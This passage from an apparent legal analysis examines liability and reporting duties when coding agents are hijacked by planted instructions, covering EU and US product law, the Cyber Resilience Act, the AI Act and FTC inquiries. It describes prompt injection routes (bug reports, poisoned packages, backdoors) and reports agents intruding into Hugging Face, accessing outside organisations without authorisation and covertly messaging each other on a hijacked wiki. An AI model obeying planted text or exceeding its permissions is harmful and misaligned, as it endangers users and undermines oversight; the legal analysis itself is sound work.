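Suppose a company requires an employee to merge 30 agent-written changes a day, averaging 300 lines each. To review all 9,000 lines in eight hours, the employee would have to read 1,125 lines an hour with no breaks. SmartBear, which sells a code review tool, studied reviews at the technology company Cisco in 2006. When reviewers went faster than 450 lines an hour, which is 40% of the speed this quota requires, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

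The employee is paid and trained, so it is reasonable to expect more skill from them than from the volunteer, and the company can afford automatic checks. But the company set a pace that made careful reading impossible, so the approval reflects the company's process more than the employee's judgement. The employee would still be at fault for ignoring a specific warning about the package. Outsiders could normally claim from the employer either way, because employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness at work. The test therefore matters most to the employee when the company decides whom to discipline, and a written complaint about the quota, made before the attack, would be valuable evidence.

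## Product liability in the European Union and the United States

A victim who cannot prove that anyone was careless may still have a claim if a defective product caused the harm. Under European product liability law, a manufacturer has to pay for such harm even if it took reasonable care, so what a maintainer could have noticed matters much less. The European Union has just rewritten its rules to cover software, including AI systems. American law differs from state to state, and courts still disagree about whether software is a product.

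### What the European directive covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so the incidents at Cline and Amazon fall under the old rules. An agent already on sale can come under the new rules later, because an update that substantially modifies a product creates a new one. An update that lets a tool run commands when it could previously only suggest code might count as a substantial modification, but a routine repair would not.

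Software is a product under the directive whether it runs on the user's machine or on the supplier's servers. Information is not a product, and recital 13, part of the directive's explanatory introduction, classes "the mere source code of software" as information. Code in some languages must be compiled before it can run, but a JavaScript package often runs as written, which makes the distinction hard to apply to a poisoned package. A court would probably treat a package published for people to run as software, because the same recital justifies treating software as a product by the damage it can do when it runs.

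The developer of a program is its manufacturer, and so is a company that puts its own name on someone else's program. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a firm that sells an agent under its own brand is therefore liable for harm to people, but not for lost money. The firm can't avoid a claim by sending the victim to the agent's original developer.

Component makers can be liable too. Under recital 36, if a manufacturer builds another company's defective component into its product, the injured person can claim from both companies. The definition of a component includes intangible items, so it covers a language model, and the model developer could be liable alongside the agent vendor. The developer has a defence if it proves that the agent's design caused the defect. This defence might succeed if the model was reasonably resistant to hijacking but the vendor connected it to a shell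 and let strangers start the agent.

### When a hijacked agent is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers the expectations of the public, the product's design and instructions, its foreseeable use and any relevant cybersecurity requirements. Recital 32 states that a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective, and that a manufacturer remains liable for harmful behaviour if it designed the product to be able to develop unexpected behaviour.

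According to recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. An agent vendor therefore can't rely on documentation that mentions prompt injection or on a clause that tells customers to review the agent's work.

The vendor's best argument is that users aren't entitled to expect a language model to be immune to planted instructions, because nobody knows how to make one that is. A court might accept this about the model, but the product is the whole agent, and the vendor can limit what a deceived model can do. It would be hard to defend an agent that installs a package from an unknown source without asking for approval, on a machine that holds passwords. The vendor would have a much better case if the agent could only propose changes on a separate branch and one unusual attack got past a well-tested filter.

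Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. Evidence that a newer model resists more attacks is useful in a negligence claim, but does not prove a defect on its own.

### Harm partly caused by an attacker

Article 13 is the most important provision for a hijacking. If a defective product and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's role does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a third party who exploits a product's cybersecurity vulnerability. The vendor of a defective agent therefore cannot reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the person who planted the instructions.

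The same rule applies when a maintainer is careless. If a defective agent writes a backdoor and the maintainer merges it without opening the lock file, the vendor still owes a downstream victim full compensation. The vendor may then be able to recover part of the money from others who are liable.

Article 13 helps a claimant only after they have established that the product was defective and caused the damage. A successful attack does not by itself prove a defect.

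The victim's own fault can still reduce the compensation. Someone who turns off every confirmation and runs an agent on a computer full of private files may have to bear part of the loss. A downstream user who has never heard of the agent would not, unless they had ignored an update that would have removed the backdoor.

### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the vendor usually holds much of the evidence. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. This could include the agent's session log, its filter rules and the results of prompt injection tests. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and can protect trade secrets.

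A vendor cannot disclose a log it has already deleted. The directive leaves evidence held by third parties to national law, so someone suing the maker of an infected program may need a different procedure to obtain the platform's logs.

Article 10 makes proof easier in five situations. The defendant can try to rebut each presumption.

| What the court presumes | When it does so | Possible use after a hijacking |
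|---|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required | The vendor withholds the session log |
| A defect | The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The agent lacks a security measure that EU law requires |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use | An agent asked for a translation deletes the user's files |
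| A causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | An attacker erases files on a computer with a backdoor |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that the point is likely | The claimant would otherwise have to explain why the model obeyed the planted text |

The last presumption could be the most useful against a vendor. According to recital 48, the claimant does not have to explain the AI system's characteristics or how they make the causal link harder to prove. But the claimant still needs evidence that a defect or causal link is likely, and even that may be difficult to get without the session log.

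### Defences and contracts

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. The court considers the most advanced knowledge available, so it does not matter what the manufacturer itself knew. Agent vendors can hardly use this defence for hijacking in general, because researchers had publicly demonstrated the hijacking of coding agents by March 2025. The defence might cover an entirely new kind of attack, but it would not cover a new wording of a familiar one.

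Manufacturers can also normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from an update under the manufacturer's control or from the manufacturer's failure to supply a necessary security update. The directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates. But if a vendor could repair a flaw like Plugin4Shell and did not, it could not defend itself by arguing that the agent was safe when first sold.

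A manufacturer is not liable for a product that it did not place on the market, which makes liability harder to assign when someone steals publishing credentials. According to recital 49, this defence covers a product that left the manufacturing process through someone else's act and against the manufacturer's will. If the Cline release had come under the new rules, Cline could have argued that the intruder published it. A user could have replied that Cline had put the program on the market long before, and that the weakness lay in how it supplied updates. The text does not settle which view is right. A company that merges a hijacked agent's backdoor and publishes the release itself cannot use this defence, even if it did not know about the backdoor.

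Under Article 15, neither a contract nor national law can limit or exclude the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. A vendor's liability cap of 12 months' fees would therefore have no effect on a claim under the directive. Companies can still use contracts to divide the cost among themselves. For example, a manufacturer can agree to waive its right to reclaim compensation from a small software company whose component it uses.

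The injured person has three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, so it could expire before anyone uses a long-dormant backdoor.

### Two victims of the same backdoor

The directive favours claimants on the attacker's role but limits who can claim and for what. Only natural persons (humans, not companies) have a right to compensation. Article 6 covers death, personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work.

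Suppose a company sells a program for organising files, and a stranger uses a bug report to hijack its coding agent into adding a backdoor. The company publishes the new version without noticing the backdoor. The attacker erases the family photographs on one customer's laptop and shuts down a design firm's servers for three days. The customer pays €800 to recover the photographs, and the firm loses €60,000 of business (both sums are invented).

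| | Customer with erased photographs | Firm with stopped servers |
|---|---|---|
| Can this victim claim under the directive? | Yes, as a natural person | No, as a company |
| What kind of loss is it? | Destruction of private data | Lost business income |
| What does the directive provide? | €800, plus compensation for distress if national law allows it | Nothing |
| What other claims are there? | Contract and national liability law | Contract and national liability law |

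The customer recovers the whole €800. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), the new rules also abolish the €500 that victims previously had to bear for property damage. But if the customer could restore the photographs from a backup at no cost, there might be no material loss to compensate. If nobody could restore them, national law would determine whether the customer could be compensated for their sentimental value.

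Small changes in the facts would defeat the claim. If the customer were a photographer who also used the pictures for work, the directive would not cover their loss, because recital 22 excludes data with any professional use. A damaged laptop that the photographer used both at home and at work would still qualify, because the rule for physical property is less strict. If the attacker had copied the photographs without erasing them, the invasion of privacy would fall under data protection law. A backdoor that only steals passwords may therefore cause no damage that the directive covers.

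The firm would gain little from being a sole trader. A sole trader is a natural person, but the directive does not cover servers used only for work, and recital 24 excludes purely financial loss. A hospital whose servers stopped would also have no claim under the directive, but a patient injured as a result could claim against the program's manufacturer.

The argument for excluding businesses is partly the same as the one for the economic loss rule, and lawmakers also wanted to prevent too many claims over professional data. But businesses are likely to bear most of the cost of a poisoned package, so the directive gives private individuals a strong claim without covering much of the total loss. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, and lawmakers disagree about reviving such rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies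 clash over AI liability rules*.

### Whether the agent or the altered program was defective

The customer's easiest claim is against the company that sold the file organiser. A program with a backdoor for criminals is plainly less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The company is liable even if its staff reviewed the change carefully, and it cannot avoid liability by blaming the attacker. It would struggle to prove that nobody could have discovered the backdoor, since comparing the lock file with the official package registry would have revealed the altered address.

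The agent could be a second defective product. The vendor is probably not liable as a component maker, because the agent was a tool used to make the file organiser and never became part of it, just as a factory machine is not a component of the cars it helps build. The company developed and published the program under its own name, which weakens the argument a lawyer might make that the code the agent wrote was a component supplied by the vendor.

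The customer can still claim directly against the vendor, because the directive protects anyone injured by a defective product, including people who never used it. This claim is harder because the customer has to show that the agent was unsafe and that its defect led to the erased photographs through a merge, a release and the attacker's later intrusion. In a claim against the file organiser's maker, the customer has to prove only the last part of that chain.

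If both products were defective, the vendor and the file organiser's maker can each be liable for the full €800, though the customer can collect it only once. The model developer could also be liable if a defect in its model made the agent defective.

The case would be simpler if a poisoned agent deleted the user's own files, as the prompt planted in Amazon Q was meant to do, because the agent would be the only defective product. A hobbyist who lost private photographs could claim compensation from the vendor, but a professional programmer who lost a client's code could not.

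The maker of the file organiser would also be liable if the backdoor came from a free library it had built into the program, even if the open source exemption protected the library's author.

### Which member states have changed their law

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Only Hungary had done so by 24 June, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's survey *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). Croatia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden had published drafts. Another 13 states, including France, Poland and Spain, had made no significant public progress.

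Germany has since enacted its new law, which parliament passed on 8 October and the government published on 27 October, Januschewsky reports. From 9 December the law will cover apps and AI systems and allow consumers to claim for lost data, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. As of 4 December, Austria had only a ministry's draft, and the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

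If a country passed its national law late, the customer with the erased photographs could not sue the manufacturer under the directive, because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. National courts would have to interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the customer might be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

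National laws may also differ, although Article 3 of the directive generally bars rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own. The Finnish and Swedish drafts omit the word "excessive" from the presumption for cases that are difficult to prove, which would help someone suing over an AI agent but may conflict with Article 3. Finland also plans to keep its existing rule that manufacturers cannot rely on the state-of-knowledge defence, an exception the directive expressly allows.

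### Design defects and warnings in American law

American product liability is mainly state law, and the rules depend on the type of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and its maker is liable even if it took every possible care. The infected file organiser seems to fit, because its maker never intended it to contain a backdoor. A court might hesitate because every copy contained the same code, and manufacturing defects typically affect only some of the items produced.

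A claim against the agent vendor would usually allege a design defect, because the agent worked as designed and the design let an outsider redirect it. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. This test resembles negligence, which also weighs precautions against risk, so liability for design defects is often not strict in practice. Some states instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and California allows claimants to use either test.

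The CapScope experiment shows how the argument over an alternative design might go. A claimant could argue that CapScope's separate permissions for each agent prove a safer design was possible. The vendor would answer that these permissions made the work much slower, and that a small test does not show the design would succeed in a commercial product. A safer default setting would be easier to defend as an alternative because its drawbacks are so small.

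A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn about a foreseeable risk. A failure-to-warn claim is fairly weak for prompt injection in general, since vendors' documentation already mentions it. The claim is stronger for a specific risk that a deployer could easily miss, such as that of sharing access keys between repositories, which the GitLost leak revealed. The claimant would still have to show that the deployer would have read the warning and acted on it.

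A good warning does not always protect the vendor. Under the Restatement, a manufacturer that can reasonably remove a danger through a safer design should normally do so instead of warning about it. The European position is similar. The two systems treat the attacker differently, however. American law has no general counterpart to Article 13, so the vendor could still try to argue that the attacker's crime was a superseding cause.

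The design firm would probably fare badly in the United States too, because the economic loss rule also limits product liability claims.

### Whether software is a product

The Restatement defines a product mainly as tangible property sold for use or consumption, but includes other things that are distributed and used in a similar way. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be one when it fails to do its job. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that an algorithm used to assess whether defendants should be released before trial was not a product under New Jersey law.

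The leading ruling on generative AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that the design of a chatbot app had contributed to his death. The company argued that product liability law did not cover its app because the app was software, not a tangible good. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida rejected this argument, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains.

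The judge treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to the order quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The legal guide Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes this as extending the reasoning courts had used for the design of social media platforms.

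That distinction suits a claim over a hijacked coding agent. The victim could object to specific design choices, such as letting the agent run a command from a bug report without approval, rather than to an opinion or a story. The vendor might argue that code is expression. A court could still treat the claim as one about function, without deciding how much protection code deserves as speech, because a backdoor harms people through what it does on their computers.

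*Garcia* is weak authority, however. The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, before anyone had proved a defect, and other courts do not have to follow the ruling. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Character.AI and Google had agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits, including product liability claims, and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The court then dismissed *Garcia*, according to Mealey's *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026), so no jury decided whether the app was defective. The case also concerned a death, so it did not raise the problem of purely financial loss that most victims of malicious code would face.

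### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would end much of the dispute by treating AI systems as products under federal law. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, the bill would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by an AI system.

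Under the bill, a claimant could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise or a product that was unreasonably dangerous when sold. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue within four years, according to a summary published by Mondaq. The bill would cover harm that occurred before it became law if the lawsuit came afterwards, which the summary describes as potentially unfair to defendants. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that state law would remain in force except where it conflicted with the bill.

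The bill would give a victim of a hijacked agent a clearer way to sue the vendor, but the victim would still have to prove the claim and show that the defect was closely enough connected to the harm. It would limit the vendor's strict liability if the deployer had made a major unauthorised change to the product. This limit might protect a vendor whose customer had removed a safety filter from the agent's code, but it should help less when a deployer, like Cline, switched off a restriction through a setting the vendor provided.

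The bill has made little progress. Two more senators joined as sponsors in March 2026, but as of June its latest recorded action was still its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, according to wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act*. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

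## Security and reporting duties set by law

A regulator can fine a careless company even if no victim sues. Recent laws also set deadlines for reporting attacks, which can get a warning to users before a backdoor does more damage. The EU's main software security law applies to companies that sell software products. The newest AI laws in Europe and the United States apply mostly to developers of the most advanced models. A volunteer whose agent was hijacked usually has no duties under these laws.

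### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers software supplied in the EU as a commercial activity. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, a term that covers much the same companies as in product liability law. A free program can count as commercial if the company behind it uses it to sell other services, so Cline would probably be a manufacturer. The Act does not apply to people who contribute code to projects they are not responsible for, and open-source stewards have lighter duties.

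A coding agent that people install is a product under the Act. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Act does not cover software that runs remotely unless that software supports the functions of such a product. The Act might therefore cover Copilot's hosted agent when an installed code editor depends on it, but not when someone assigns the agent an issue on GitHub's website.

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to assess their products' security risks and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. They must exercise "due diligence" when they build in other people's components, including free ones. A company that accepted a package from an unfamiliar address without checking it would therefore struggle to show that it complied. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must repair it in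 its own product and report it to the component's maintainer. It must also share any fix it has written, which could save a volunteer maintainer a lot of work.

Manufacturers will also need a procedure for handling vulnerability reports from outsiders and a contact point that is not purely automated. Cline did not answer the researcher for 39 days, which would be hard to reconcile with these duties. A manufacturer must also use its risk assessment when producing and delivering its software, and the bot with the flaw shared a cache with the build that produced Cline's releases. This weakens any argument Cline could make that the flaw was in a bot in its repository, not in the product it supplied.

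### Reporting duties since September 2026

The reporting duties took effect first. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting their products' security, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. The duties cover products already on the market, even ones the manufacturer no longer supports.

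An incident is severe if it has introduced malicious code into a product or a user's systems, or could do so. A manufacturer that ships a backdoor must report it even if nobody has used it yet. If these rules had applied to the unauthorised Cline release, Cline would probably have had to report it, even if it had repeated its argument that OpenClaw is not malicious, because an incident is also severe if it harms a product's ability to protect the integrity of important data or functions.

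Manufacturers do not have to report a vulnerability that nobody has exploited, though they can do so voluntarily. GitHub would not have had to report the Trail of Bits demonstration, and Cline would not have had to report the warning it received on 1 January.

The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. According to Addleshaw Goddard's description of Commission guidance, a manufacturer becomes aware when an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty that the problem exists. A customer's complaint or a news story can prompt this assessment, but the deadlines depend on how quickly the manufacturer carries it out. The final report on a severe incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification, and the final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or workaround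 becomes available.

Reports go through a single online platform to a national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users what happened and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. If the manufacturer does not do so in time, the national team can warn users instead.

Failing to report can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they can be fined for missing the later ones. A pending package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, would create one entry point for reports under several EU laws, but Addleshaw Goddard says it would leave those laws' different thresholds and deadlines in place.

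### Who reports what after a backdoor ships

This example uses invented dates and returns to the company whose hijacked coding agent added a backdoor to its file organiser. The company's staff confirm the backdoor at 10:00 on Tuesday 2 March 2027. At 10:00 on 8 March, the design firm, one of the file organiser's customers, confirms that the attacker copied personal data of the firm's clients. At 10:00 on 9 March, the agent's vendor confirms that a stranger's text hijacked its agent. The model developer learns on 10 March that its model was involved, and the vendor releases a repair on 16 March.

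| Party | What it reports | First deadline | Later deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the file organiser | Malicious code in its product | 3 March, 10:00 | Notification by 5 March, 10:00; final report by 5 April |
| Agent vendor | An exploited vulnerability in its agent | 10 March, 10:00 | Notification by 12 March, 10:00; final report by 30 March |
| Model developer | A serious cybersecurity breach involving its model | 15 March | Updates every four weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days after that |
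| Design firm | A personal data breach, to the data protection authority | 11 March, 10:00 | Must also tell its clients if the risk to them is high |

The file organiser's maker clearly has to report. The Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. That definition fits an agent that obeys hidden text in a bug report, even if its vendor argues that the product has no vulnerability because the agent worked as designed.

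The model developer's reporting deadline comes from a voluntary code under the EU AI Act and applies only if the breach is serious. One infected file organiser might not count as a serious breach, but a backdoor in software used by thousands of companies probably would. Hosting the project's code does not by itself require a platform to report the backdoor under the Cyber Resilience Act. The platform may have duties as a cloud provider under NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of important services, if the incident disrupts its own service.

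### The AI Act and coding agents

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for high-risk AI systems. These systems must resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses, and their providers must report serious incidents. These rules would address hijacking well, but most coding agents are not high-risk systems.

Some systems are high-risk because they are intended for listed uses such as employment, education, policing and critical infrastructure. General programming is not on the list, but an agent that also rated programmers' performance could be high-risk because of that function. A deployer that repurposed a general agent for a listed use could take on the provider's duties.

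The other group consists mainly of safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed this category to components intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A system meant only for user assistance or automation does not qualify. An agent that writes software for an insulin pump is therefore not itself a safety component, though the pump's maker remains responsible for the software.

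The same amendments postponed the Act's high-risk rules. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Act classifies systems mainly by purpose, but the danger of a coding agent depends mostly on its permissions. An agent that can publish a widely used package could therefore do more damage than many listed systems without being subject to the high-risk rules.

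The underlying model is more likely to be covered. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced ones, to assess and reduce those risks, protect the models with adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The chairs of the code's safety chapter assumed only five to 15 companies would have these duties. The duties do not apply to an agent vendor that builds on another company's model.

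The cybersecurity duty is mainly to prevent theft of the model, and does not require the model to resist every planted instruction. The duty to assess risk is broader. Under the code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers should consider the other software into which they can reasonably foresee a model being integrated. A developer that tested its model only as a chatbot, knowing that customers would give it a shell and a publishing token, would have assessed the risk poorly.

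The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. The first report must describe the harm and the chain of events that led to it, and the final report must include a root cause analysis that covers the inputs that contributed. Developers must keep this documentation for at least five years. An investigator might therefore find an account of the planted text long after the platform has deleted its logs, if the developer knew about the attack and had access to the text.

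### The AI Office's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes its powers as escalating. The Office can first demand documents and information, then evaluate a model itself and require the developer to fix it or take it off the market.

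The first test of these powers concerns the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October, without naming the companies, that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

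The Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face intrusion was mainly caused by an unreleased internal research model. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The code supports this reading because its signatories agree to manage risk during development as well as after release. But the code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act, so a court might side with the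 companies.

A hijacked commercial coding agent would not raise this problem, because its model is already on the market. But the AI Office would have to show that the hijacking revealed a failure to manage systemic risk, and a single backdoor in a small program is very unlikely to show that.

Another OpenAI incident shows how much reporting depends on the developer noticing the problem. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and posted about 18,000 messages there to communicate with each other. Outside researchers discovered this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI later filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when it received the report, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. A model developer may find a hijacked coding agent even harder to spot,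 because the evidence is often in a customer's repository.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general law like the Cyber Resilience Act. Instead, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on its older power to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something important, so a vendor could face FTC action if it advertised that its agent always asks before running a command and the agent did not. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

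The unfairness test could apply to a hijacking even if the vendor promised nothing. Downstream users cannot reasonably avoid a backdoor hidden in a program they trust, and many small losses can add up to a substantial injury. The FTC would still have to show that the vendor's practice was likely to cause the injury and that a safer default would not have inconvenienced users too much. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), which involved a hotel company that hackers had broken into three times, a federal appeals court confirmed that poor cybersecurity can be unfair. The FTC also applied the idea to free components in 2022, when it warned companies that they could break the law by failing to repair a serious flaw in Log4j, an open source logging tool.

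The FTC's power has limits. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order requiring a company to have "reasonable" security because the order was too vague to enforce. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2021, it has also been much harder for the FTC to recover money for consumers, so a victim is more likely to see the company change its practices than to receive compensation.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC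 has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law. If it does, its complaint could be the first official US statement of what security AI agent vendors owe the public.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York. Neither law covers a deployer or an agent vendor that builds on another company's model.

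An ordinary hijacking would not meet California's definition of a critical safety incident, and New York's largely follows it.

| Critical safety incident in California | Would a hijacked coding agent qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals or alters a model's weights, and this results in death or injury | No, because the attacker changes what the model reads, not the model |
| A catastrophic risk materialises: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Only in an extreme case, such as a backdoor that disables many hospitals |
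| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | Possibly, if someone is hurt and hijacking counts as loss of control |
| A model deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Probably not, because a hijacked agent usually deceives its user |

Even a very expensive backdoor might not reach the $1 billion threshold, because the law counts damage to property, and much of the cost would be lost business and staff time. These laws are meant for disasters caused by powerful models. Among American reporting duties, a backdoor is most likely to trigger a much older one, which exists in every state and requires companies to notify people when certain personal information about them is stolen.

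### Using a breach in a civil claim

None of these laws gives victims a simple right to compensation, but a breach can support another claim. Under the American doctrine of negligence per se, a court can treat the breach of a safety statute as carelessness in itself if the claimant belongs to the group the statute protects and suffered the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. The claimant must also prove causation, and the economic loss rule may bar a claim for purely financial loss.

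Courts disagree about using the FTC's law this way. In 2019, a federal judge in Georgia allowed it in litigation over personal data stolen from Equifax, a credit reporting company. The same year, a federal appeals court refused it in a case about a supermarket chain, *In re SuperValu*, because Congress had left enforcement to the FTC. California's SB 53 would face a similar objection, since only the state's Attorney General can seek its penalties.

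In the EU, breaching a legal security duty helps the injured person most in a product liability claim, where it can lead the court to presume that the product was defective. Once the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements apply in December 2027, the customer whose photographs were erased could rely on a breach of them in a claim against the maker of the file organiser. The maker's failure to report on time would help the customer less, because a late report does not make the program itself less safe.

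German law might help the design firm, which cannot claim under the directive. It requires anyone who culpably breaks a statute intended to protect others to compensate them, which can include compensation for purely financial loss. The firm would have to persuade a court that the Cyber Resilience Act is intended to protect individual businesses and their income, not just the security of the market. If it succeeded, it might then be able to recover the €60,000 that other rules leave uncompensated.

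A failure to warn can only cause harm that comes after it. Suppose the file organiser's maker confirmed the backdoor on 2 March but told nobody until 20 March. A customer whose files the attacker erased on 12 March could argue that a prompt warning would have saved them. A customer who lost files on 1 March could not make that argument, but could still sue over the backdoor itself.

Companies may worry that reporting will help people sue them. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the "mere act of notification" does not increase liability, and the AI Act's code states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether the code's principle will hold in practice. A claimant who obtained the report could still use it to show when a company knew about the attack.

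### Whether compliance becomes paperwork

Critics worry that companies will respond to such laws by producing documents instead of improving security, then cite those documents as proof that they were careful. Tech Policy Press wrote that the first months of enforcement would help determine whether the AI Act becomes meaningful or remains "largely a set of obligations on paper". The risk is real because much of the system relies on companies' own assessments. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, for example, manufacturers of most ordinary products can certify their own compliance. A company could write a thorough risk assessment for its coding agent and still let strangers start the agent while it has access to a publishing token.

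Reporting deadlines can also encourage companies to investigate slowly, because the deadlines run only from when a company is reasonably certain it has something to report. Regulators could counter this by asking when the company received the first credible warning, as well as when it reached its conclusion.

Documented compliance with the law protects a firm in court less than critics suggest. American courts generally treat compliance with a statute as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still find that the firm should have done more. Under the EU's product liability directive, compliance excuses a manufacturer only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect, which is unlikely when a law requires security in general terms. Some proposals would change this by giving compliant firms a safe harbour.

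The objection also applies to some duties more than others. A published framework or risk assessment can look good while changing very little. A warning that reaches users or an update that removes the backdoor is much harder to fake, and customers can check both. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said after OpenAI's report on the wiki that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company intends to take. The AI Office's refusal to accept the companies' voluntary documents suggests that it reads what they send, although it has not yet fined anyone under these rules.

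## Dividing the loss: a worked example

After a hijacking, a court may find that the deployer, the agent vendor and some of the victims were all careless, while the attacker, who is most to blame, is missing. American states disagree about whether the victims or the careless companies should then bear the attacker's share of the loss. In the example below, the victims recover $2.5 million if they bear that share and $9.5 million if the companies do.

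### How courts divide a loss

Under comparative fault, a jury gives each party a percentage of the responsibility, and the claimant's percentage reduces what they recover. A few states still refuse compensation to a claimant who was careless at all, and many others refuse it if the claimant was mostly to blame.

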